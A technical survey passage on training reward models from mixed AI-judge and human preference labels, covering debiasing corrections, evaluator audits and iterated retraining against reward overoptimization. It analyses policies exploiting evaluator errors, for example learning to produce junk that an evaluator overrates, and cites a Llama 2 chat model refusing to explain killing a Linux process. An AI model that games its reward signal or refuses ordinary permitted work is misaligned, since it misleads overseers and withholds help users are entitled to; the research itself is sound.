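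Xia and colleagues allow the gold labels to be for responses from a different policy than the silver labels. They multiply each difference by a weight, which is the probability that the silver-labelled policy would write both responses divided by the probability that the gold-labelled policy would. If the silver-labelled policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the weight is six. When the policies are far apart, a few pairs get very large weights and dominate the correction. Reweighting old gold labels therefore works only while the current policy stays fairly close to the one that wrote the gold-labelled responses.

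Their Theorem 1 bounds how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable. With N silver labels and n gold ones, the bound is proportional to

[ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ] / (βε)

where v measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, β is the strength of DPO's KL penalty, and ε is a lower limit on the weights and on the reference policy's probabilities. The second term suggests that n gold labels do the work of n/ν. At 20% disagreement, 500 would count as 2,500, far more than the 610 in the win-rate example. The theorem leaves out constants, and these matter here. A yes-or-no label never has a variance above 0.25, so a disagreement rate of 0.20 is only a small improvement. Disagreement among annotators also sets a floor under ν that no judge can get below. And since long texts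 have tiny probabilities, ε is so small that the bound can't predict the size of the shortfall, only how it changes with more labels.

### What the corrected losses achieved

*DeDPO* used 5,000 human-labeled image pairs and hid three quarters of the labels from the corrected method. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model supplied the silver labels, which matched people's choices on about 80% of pairs. The table shows the results for two image generators on PickScore, an automatic measure of people's preferences between images.

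| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 gold | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 gold and 3,750 silver, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 gold and 3,750 silver, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 gold | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected method matched training on four times as many gold labels, while plain mixing helped little or not at all, but the differences are small. The researchers also tried silver labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. That is no better than chance, so its labels should add nothing. On SDXL, the corrected score with CLIP's labels was 22.57, the same as with gold labels alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, it was 21.90, almost as good as with the much better judge, so part of the gain on that model probably didn't come from information in the silver labels. On a second dataset, HPDv2, quadrupling the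 gold labels barely changed the scores, which left little room for silver labels to improve them.

*DeDPO* also held the gold labels at about 1,200 and increased the silver ones. With plain mixing, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 silver pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout. The correction made a gold share of about 1% safe in this test, but 98,000 silver pairs were no more useful than 3,000. The information limit derived from Aouad and colleagues' model also implies limited gains from adding silver labels, though a pretrained judge like this one can in principle exceed that limit.

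Xia and colleagues ran most of their tests with artificial errors. They took a set of gold labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the gold labels on 20% of the pairs. For the last row of the table below, they used a real judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that agreed with the gold source 62% of the time. The table shows win rates, which can be compared only within a row because the opponents and automatic evaluators differ between rows.

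| Task | Mixed | Corrected | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, flipped labels | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, flipped labels | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The gold labels came from people only in the second and third rows. Language models stood in for them in the other two.

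Random flips are a mild test of a method for removing bias. They make every preference look weaker but don't favour any kind of response, so the better response still usually wins, whereas a real judge may consistently favour long or flattering answers. The last row is more realistic, and there the correction closed about 60% of the gap between mixed and all-gold training. Xia and colleagues didn't report a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with gold labels, so their experiments don't show how much the silver labels contributed. The correction may have helped largely by limiting the damage from the silver labels.

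The paper's second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry formula. During training, the policy writes new responses, and DIPO directly estimates how often people would prefer them to the reference policy's, then corrects that estimate with gold labels. The error in the weights and the error in the judge's predictions appear in DIPO's bound only as a product, so a small error in one offsets a larger error in the other. For example, errors of 0.3 and 0.2 contribute 0.06. On summaries with flipped labels, the win rate was 66.2% with mixed labels, 71.7% with the correction and 85.3% with gold labels throughout. A version that gave gold labels extra weight reached 77.6%. That fits the win-rate example, where the best weight on the silver labels was well below 1.

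### Sending difficult pairs to people

The corrections above need gold labels on randomly chosen pairs. One can also send people only the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on these labels.
2. The reward model scores its own training pairs. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's label.
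3. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the scores strongly favour the other response, they flip the label. They send pairs from just above that point to people.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on silver labels from the upper part of the ranking. It skips the doubtful pairs in between.
5. After several rounds on a random quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. The policy then trains on those labels with DPO.

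People labelled 6% of the pairs in a dataset of assistant replies and 7% in a dataset of summaries. The reward model's accuracy was 89.6% on the replies, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on the summaries, compared with GPT-4o's 78.8%. The table shows the trained policies' win rates against the starting policy, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Assistant replies | Summaries |
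|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than full human labelling, but its gold labels aren't purely human. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it disagreed with, 25% for the replies and 20% for the summaries. They did this because they thought many of the original labels were wrong, and policies trained on the flipped labels did win more often. But the flipping also means that the 6% of gold labels carry information from the other 94%, and that a reward model can predict them more easily than it could predict real annotators' labels. A developer who bought only 6% of the labels would have neither advantage.

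The method is also better at finding noise than bias. If GPT-4o occasionally mislabels a pair, the reward model learns the general pattern and the wrong label stands out. But if GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model learns that too, and the wrong labels end up near the top of the ranking, where people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs. A small random sample of gold labels would be more likely to expose such a bias.

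The 6% figure differs from the gold shares discussed so far, because the policy trains only on the final reward model's labels and so has a gold share of zero. People labelled about 24% of the pairs in the quarter of the replies dataset used to develop the evaluator. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the reward model's accuracy on the replies was about 75% after five rounds without human labels. Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or skipping doubtful pairs, did no better. The full method reached 87.7%. A small number of gold labels can have little effect unless developers give them extra weight and remove the worst silver labels.

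### Training an evaluator on its own labels

*West-of-N*, the self-labelling method mentioned earlier, needs no gold labels beyond the first batch. For each prompt, its preference model picks the best and worst of 64 responses from the policy. The new reward model trains on these self-labelled pairs and an equal number of human-labelled (gold) pairs.

Choosing the best and worst responses makes the labels more reliable. If the preference model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough responses per prompt, people would prefer the chosen best to the chosen worst with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, which is 90% for ε = 0.05. But this assumes the error limit holds for every possible pair. In the earlier example with one junk response in 1,000, about 6% of sets of 64 would contain junk, and the method would nearly always label the junk as the best response, so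 the new reward model would learn to score junk highly.

In the experiments, the researchers started with half of the available human labels. Adding self-labelled pairs improved the reward models about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, or more. Accuracy rose by at most about 2.3%, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about 1%. The self-labelled pairs probably helped because they came from the current policy, while the human-labelled pairs compared other models' responses. The gain was larger when the first preference model was better. Training the evaluator on data that was half gold labels worked here, but developers can't necessarily repeat the process indefinitely, because each new evaluator would inherit the previous one's bias.

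### Using gold labels to steer silver ones

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues mostly use gold labels to decide which silver labels to collect. In the first stage of their pipeline, the reward model trains on silver labels and is tested on gold ones. In each of the stage's eight rounds, the researchers find gold pairs that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs for language models to label. They retrieve eight new pairs for a wrong prediction, four for a correct prediction made with 60% confidence, and one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence.

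In the much larger second stage, the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels are used to select which pairs to keep. The share of gold labels in the final reward model's training data is therefore close to zero, but gold labels influence nearly every step. The final model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 79.3 points on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. The second stage is the weak point because pairs on which the best first-stage model is already confident skip relabelling, so a bias it acquired in the first stage can go uncorrected.

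In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a small gold dataset to decide how much every other label counts. They multiply each training pair's loss by a weight that starts at 1. After training a reward model for a while, they calculate, for each pair, how the model's loss on the gold dataset would have changed if that pair had counted slightly more. They raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered this loss, reduce the other weights, and repeat.

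One experiment combined 45,000 human labels from the chatbot comparison site Arena with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people on 68% of pairs. Without weights, the reward model trained on human labels alone did best, but weighting the labels put the mixture ahead. Human labels made up 29% of the mixture in both cases, so developers can't predict from the fraction of gold labels alone whether a mixture will work. The weighted version also benefited from 3,000 further human labels, on expert-level prompts like those in the test, which were used to set the weights.

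Human labels also need weighting if they come from the wrong people or prompts for the task. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on 155,000 Arena labels and tested it on preferences about science, mathematics and code, which came from qualified annotators and from checking answers. Its loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by always predicting 50%. Weighting the same labels reduced the loss to 0.557. For a specialized task, most labels in a large human-labeled dataset may therefore not be good enough to treat as gold.

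Weighting can fail where the debiased losses would succeed. Driss and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that selecting the right training examples removes a systematic labelling error even when further training on the gold examples can't. But in that model half of the labels are correct, and the correct ones are otherwise representative. A judge that always picks the longer answer is right on many pairs, but keeping only those pairs would still teach the evaluator that longer answers win. Only the gold labels include pairs where the shorter answer wins, and the debiased losses use those pairs directly.

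The weights can also overfit the gold dataset. In some runs with expert-level prompts, the loss on that dataset kept falling while the loss on separate test pairs rose. Developers therefore need to keep some gold labels out of both training and weighting.

Driss and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed number of gold labels between training and weighting. Starting from 33,000 Arena labels, they added between about 1,700 and 6,800 gold pairs on science, mathematics and code. For every number of gold pairs they tried, using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest worked best. It beat training on all of them without weights and using all of them to set the weights.

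## Checking and retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

The gold labels used to correct or weight silver ones cover only the responses that people compared. As the policy changes, it produces fewer responses like those, so the labels become less useful for measuring how well the evaluator judges new ones. Developers therefore need gold labels on current responses to check whether the evaluator still works and to retrain it if it doesn't.

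### Why old test results expire

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers add each new batch of preference data to the reward model's training set. This evidence doesn't depend on using a large reward model in place of human judges. On batches collected after its training data, a reward model typically picked the preferred response only 55 to 60% of the time in what the developers call static chats, and 50 to 55% of the time in interactive ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. After training that included the latest batch, one reward model reached 74% on that batch's static chats and 67% on its interactive ones. Some of this improvement may come from learning the batch's topics or annotators rather than changes in the policy's behavior, but in either case the older model predicted preferences in the new data poorly.

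*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the same process in a problem small enough to plot. The policy picks points on a plane, and a very small neural network learns the reward from the first policy's points. The network ranks those points accurately, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves. The true reward rises and then declines.

An evaluator doesn't always become less accurate as the policy changes. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed calibrated on the policy's changing answers, and across the whole run it would score a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. Researchers could confirm this with an answer key, but for open-ended writing developers have to pay annotators for equivalent judgments.

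### An audit and its sample size

An audit for preference training resembles Janner and colleagues' measurement of a dynamics model's error under new policies. It could work like this:

1. Draw prompts at random from those used in training, leaving out any that the evaluator has trained on. Have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. Record which response the evaluator prefers.
3. Ask people to choose, without showing them the evaluator's verdict.
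4. Calculate how often the two agree, and compare the result with the last audit.
5. Add the new labels to the evaluator's training data, and use different prompts next time.

Suppose each audit has 400 comparisons and agreement is near 70%. The standard error of one audit is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. The difference between two audits includes the sampling error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. A measured drop of 7 points is more than two standard errors and probably real, while a drop of 2 points could easily be chance.

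The table assumes that developers act on any drop larger than two standard errors and that a human label costs $1.30, the low estimate from Banerjee and colleagues. Reliably detecting a real drop takes more labels than the table suggests, because the measured drop may be smaller than the true one.

| Comparisons per audit | Cost | Chance of detecting a true 2-point drop | Chance of detecting a true 7-point drop |
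|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $520 | 8% | 54% |
| 1,600 | $2,080 | 22% | 99% |
| 6,400 | $8,320 | 67% | over 99% |

Comparing each audit only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If agreement falls by 2 points between audits, it falls by 10 points over five intervals, although no single drop stands out. Developers should therefore also compare each audit with the first one after the evaluator was last retrained.

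Frequent audits produce false alarms. Even if agreement never changes, a single comparison has about a 2% chance of showing a drop of two standard errors, and 20 independent comparisons have a 37% chance of showing at least one. Control engineers have the same problem. In *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), a controller relearns its model only when measured costs differ too much from those the model implies. The method sets its threshold to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

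Agreement can also fall because the pairs have become harder to judge. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, even an evaluator that scores every response correctly agrees with only 73% of labels when the two responses differ by one point, and with 62% when they differ by half a point. A policy that becomes more consistent will produce more pairs with small gaps. Developers can check for this by having a second person label the same pairs. If the gap shrinks from one point to half a point, agreement between the two annotators would fall too, from 61% to 53%. If the annotators agree as often as before but the evaluator doesn't, the evaluator is the more likely cause.

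Some warning signs can be detected without gold labels. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and responses with unusually high scores but little independent support. These signals can't show that the evaluator is right, because verifiers may share an error, but a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to do the next audit early.

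### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

An evaluator can pass such an audit and still mislead the policy. *Llama 2* (2023) calls reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final performance of Meta's chat model. Research on model-based reinforcement learning gives reasons to be careful with that proxy.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers train a dynamics model to predict the next state but use it to earn reward. They call the gap between these two goals objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 dynamics models on a task where a cart has to balance a pole, and found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy across the whole range of states. They then altered one good model by changing only its output layer, about 1% of its parameters. The controller's reward fell from 176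 to 98, while the model's predictions on its test data became slightly more accurate.

The researchers searched for these harmful errors on purpose, but *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong. An agent can also behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

*The Alignment Ceiling* applies the idea to language models and argues that the mismatch is harder to fix there. With a robot, researchers can compare the model's predictions with a true reward from the environment. RLHF has no such reward, so developers also depend on evaluation tools that may not match what users want. The paper puts the accuracy of reward models on held-out preferences at 60 to 75% at most. It also gives examples of failures that rising scores would not reveal, including a Llama 2 chat model that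 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate which errors do the most damage. Suppose we measure a response's quality by the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats. Suppose too that the evaluator's scores depend only on quality and are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the policy's average quality is the average of the true quality behind each score u, weighted by e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, so errors among low-scoring responses hardly matter.

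One flawed evaluator might rank the worse half of the responses in reverse order and the better half correctly. Another might rank the worse half correctly and reverse the better half, so that it gives the best response the score of an average one. Each gets a pair wrong only when both responses come from the half it reverses, which happens for a quarter of random pairs, so both are 75% accurate. The table shows the average quality that the formula gives, starting from 0.50 for the reference policy.

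| β | KL divergence (nats) | Perfect evaluator | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

An evaluator with errors in the worse half is almost as good as a perfect one, but when the errors are in the better half, quality rises at first and then falls nearly back to where it started. An audit of random pairs could not reveal the difference between these evaluators. Real evaluators make messier errors and can also give top scores to bad responses, which would do even more harm.

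*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how training shifts probability between responses. Errors on responses that the evaluator scores low, or that the policy hardly ever writes at the start of training, have a negligible effect. Underrating mediocre responses can even speed up learning by steering the policy away from them, yet accuracy counts these errors the same as the others.

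Part of each audit should therefore cover the responses the evaluator scores highest. Developers can generate many responses to a prompt, take the one with the highest score, and ask people to compare it with an ordinary one. In the earlier example of an evaluator that overrates one junk response in 1,000, the flaw lowered accuracy on random pairs by only 0.15 points, too little to detect even with 6,400 comparisons. But if developers took the top response out of 1,000 for each of 20 prompts, about 13 would be junk. This check needs only 20 human comparisons, and it can expose the problem before the policy has learned to write junk.

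High-scoring responses can also help improve the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics and refine them by comparing pairs of responses. On medical questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 22.4% after refinement with one pair of good responses. The win rate rose to 26.5% with one pair of excellent responses and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate the policies.

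### Retraining in rounds

When an audit finds a problem, the usual remedy is to label new responses, retrain the evaluator and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this cycle. In each round, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, the gold source labelled the pairs, a new reward model trained on the labels, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold source in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. The KL penalty was very weak, so policies could move more than 200 nats from the initial policy. Nearly all results are averages over eight runs.

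Retraining the reward model helped a great deal. After one round, policies more than about 200 nats from the initial policy scored below zero on the gold model. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The learned reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold scores with every round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

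Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing training data for the new reward model. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially for policies between 50 and 200 nats from the initial one. Using only the latest 1,000 labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, was clearly worse. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large, so its advantage may come from having more labels as well as more varied ones. The study did not compare this set with 4,000 labels collected entirely on the initial policy's responses, which would separate the two explanations.

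The results include one fairly clean test of whether fresh labels help. A reward model trained only on the latest labels had as many labels as the first round's reward model, and the policy trained against it also started from the initial policy. Yet it prevented the collapse that followed the first round. The main difference was that its labels covered responses from a policy that had already trained against an evaluator, including the kinds of response that such training encourages.

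Pooling the labels from different rounds worked better than combining the reward models from those rounds. With the small reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using only the newest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. *CharacterFlywheel* also supports keeping old data, because its reward models, trained on a growing collection, stayed as accurate on earlier batches or improved slightly.

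The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Resetting it to the initial policy every round and training it against the new reward model was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round began with all the KL divergence they had already accumulated. Despite the new reward model, they overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, which left the learning algorithm fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement but could not rescue the worst runs.

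Starting over means repeating the policy's training each time and losing its earlier progress. This may be unnecessary if developers stop each round before the policy overoptimizes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* kept its policy between rounds and still improved it. The method retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training responses and then measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the initial one. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way had a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF. An 8-billion-parameter reward model both supplied the gold labels and judged the results.

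This method collects no new labels. Like Xia and colleagues' correction, it gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy is likely to write. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001, so a pair that the policy had become 1,000 times as likely to write counted less than 1% more than before. This left the weights almost equal, so the method's results are weak evidence that developers can avoid fresh labels altogether. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the KL reference without correcting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, which is safe only if the evaluator is still accurate on what the policy now writes. Developers can check that with an audit, but not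 with the old labels.

The same paper found that retraining the reward model after every 25,000 or 50,000 responses gave worse results than waiting for 100,000. The researchers suspect this is because the critic starts over with each new reward model and gives poor estimates at first. This problem comes from switching evaluators abruptly, so it may not arise when the evaluator changes gradually.

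Repeated rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model that would not change if developers retrained it on the responses of a policy trained against it. Repeated retraining provably reaches such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a different response the highest-scoring one.

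### Updating the evaluator continuously

The system from Asghari and colleagues does away with separate rounds. The researchers compared four methods on a policy with 9 billion parameters:

- **Offline:** collect all labels on the initial policy's responses, train the reward model, then train the policy.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 labels, retrain both models from their starting points on all the labels so far, and collect the next labels on the new policy's responses.
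- **Online:** update both models after every 64 labels, on randomly chosen pairs of the current policy's responses.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but choose the pairs whose labels should teach the evaluator most.

The information-directed method did best, matching the performance of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold gain was measured, although a reward model trained on real human feedback, rather than people, supplied the labels and determined the wins. Each label was sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, so the labels were noisy, as human ones are.

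The paper's much larger figure, a gain of 1,000 times, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate with the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted to each method. They then extended the curves and predicted that their method with 1 million labels would match the offline method with 1 billion. The training set had only 200,000 prompts, with one label each, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone tested. The prediction is also sensitive to the fit. Going from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million requires the new method's b to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230.

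Frequent updates weren't enough to keep training stable. Earlier online methods tend to improve for a while and then collapse, and this one did too until the researchers added a small positive constant to the training signal. That signal is normally the predicted probability that a response wins, minus one half. With the constant added, a response with an even chance of winning gets slightly reinforced. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but led to worse policies.

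This loop would also be hard to run with human labelers. Using 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means more than 300 updates, and the policy has to wait for each batch. The small contracts Lambert describes deliver data weekly for about six weeks, so developers would get about six updates. That is closer to the periodic method, unless they can collect preferences from users of a live product.

### Does freshness matter more than the gold share?

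In all four methods, the policy learns only from the evaluator's probabilities, so the gold share is zero. The experiments can't show whether having fresh gold labels matters more than how many of them the policy trains on directly, because the one ablation that changes the gold share also removes the reward model.

In that version, the policy learned directly from new labels, so its gold share was one. It did somewhat better than the offline method, whose policy learned from an evaluator trained on old responses, but much worse than the online method with a reward model. New labels therefore helped even without an evaluator, and adding one helped further, although it lowered the gold share to zero.

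Other differences complicate both comparisons. Unlike the offline method, the online method with a reward model trains the policy on additional pairs and adds the positive constant to the training signal. The comparison between offline and periodic training is cleaner because they use the same update rules and differ mainly in which policy wrote the labelled responses. Periodic training did much better, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' result for the latest labels.

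A direct test would fix the number of gold labels and separately vary whether they cover old or current responses and what fraction of the policy's training pairs have them. SEA, which used a gold share of 0.7, doesn't provide this test either, because it collected all its labels on current responses. For now, the evidence supports collecting gold labels on current responses and using them to train the evaluator. The gold share may still matter, particularly when the evaluator has a bias that its own training labels fail to correct.

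### Choosing which comparisons people label

Some comparisons of current responses are more informative than others. For each prompt, the information-directed method generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of each pair, and the method sends the pair with the most varied predictions to the gold source. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label on that pair would teach the evaluator almost nothing. The predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

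Choosing responses by how uncertain each one is individually can produce uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that favour responses whose advantage over a fixed baseline is uncertain. Suppose there are three possible responses, a good one that serves as the baseline and two equally bad ones. The comparison between the bad responses and the good one is uncertain, so the method keeps sampling the bad ones. But it then compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

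If developers always compare new responses with those of a weak reference policy, the new response nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. Their guarantee covers only a simplified problem with a fixed list of responses and no prompts, but the design is also useful in practice for language models. If developers choose the prompts at random, the same labels also measure whether people prefer the new policy to the old one, which is the most direct check for overoptimization.

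Pairs chosen for their uncertainty can't be used to audit the evaluator, because it will agree with people on only slightly more than half of them even if it works well on most of what the policy writes. With 1,000 gold labels for a round, developers could use 400 on random pairs, 50 on the evaluator's highest-scoring responses, and 550 on pairs chosen for their training value. After recording the audit's result, they can add all 1,000 to the evaluator's next training set.
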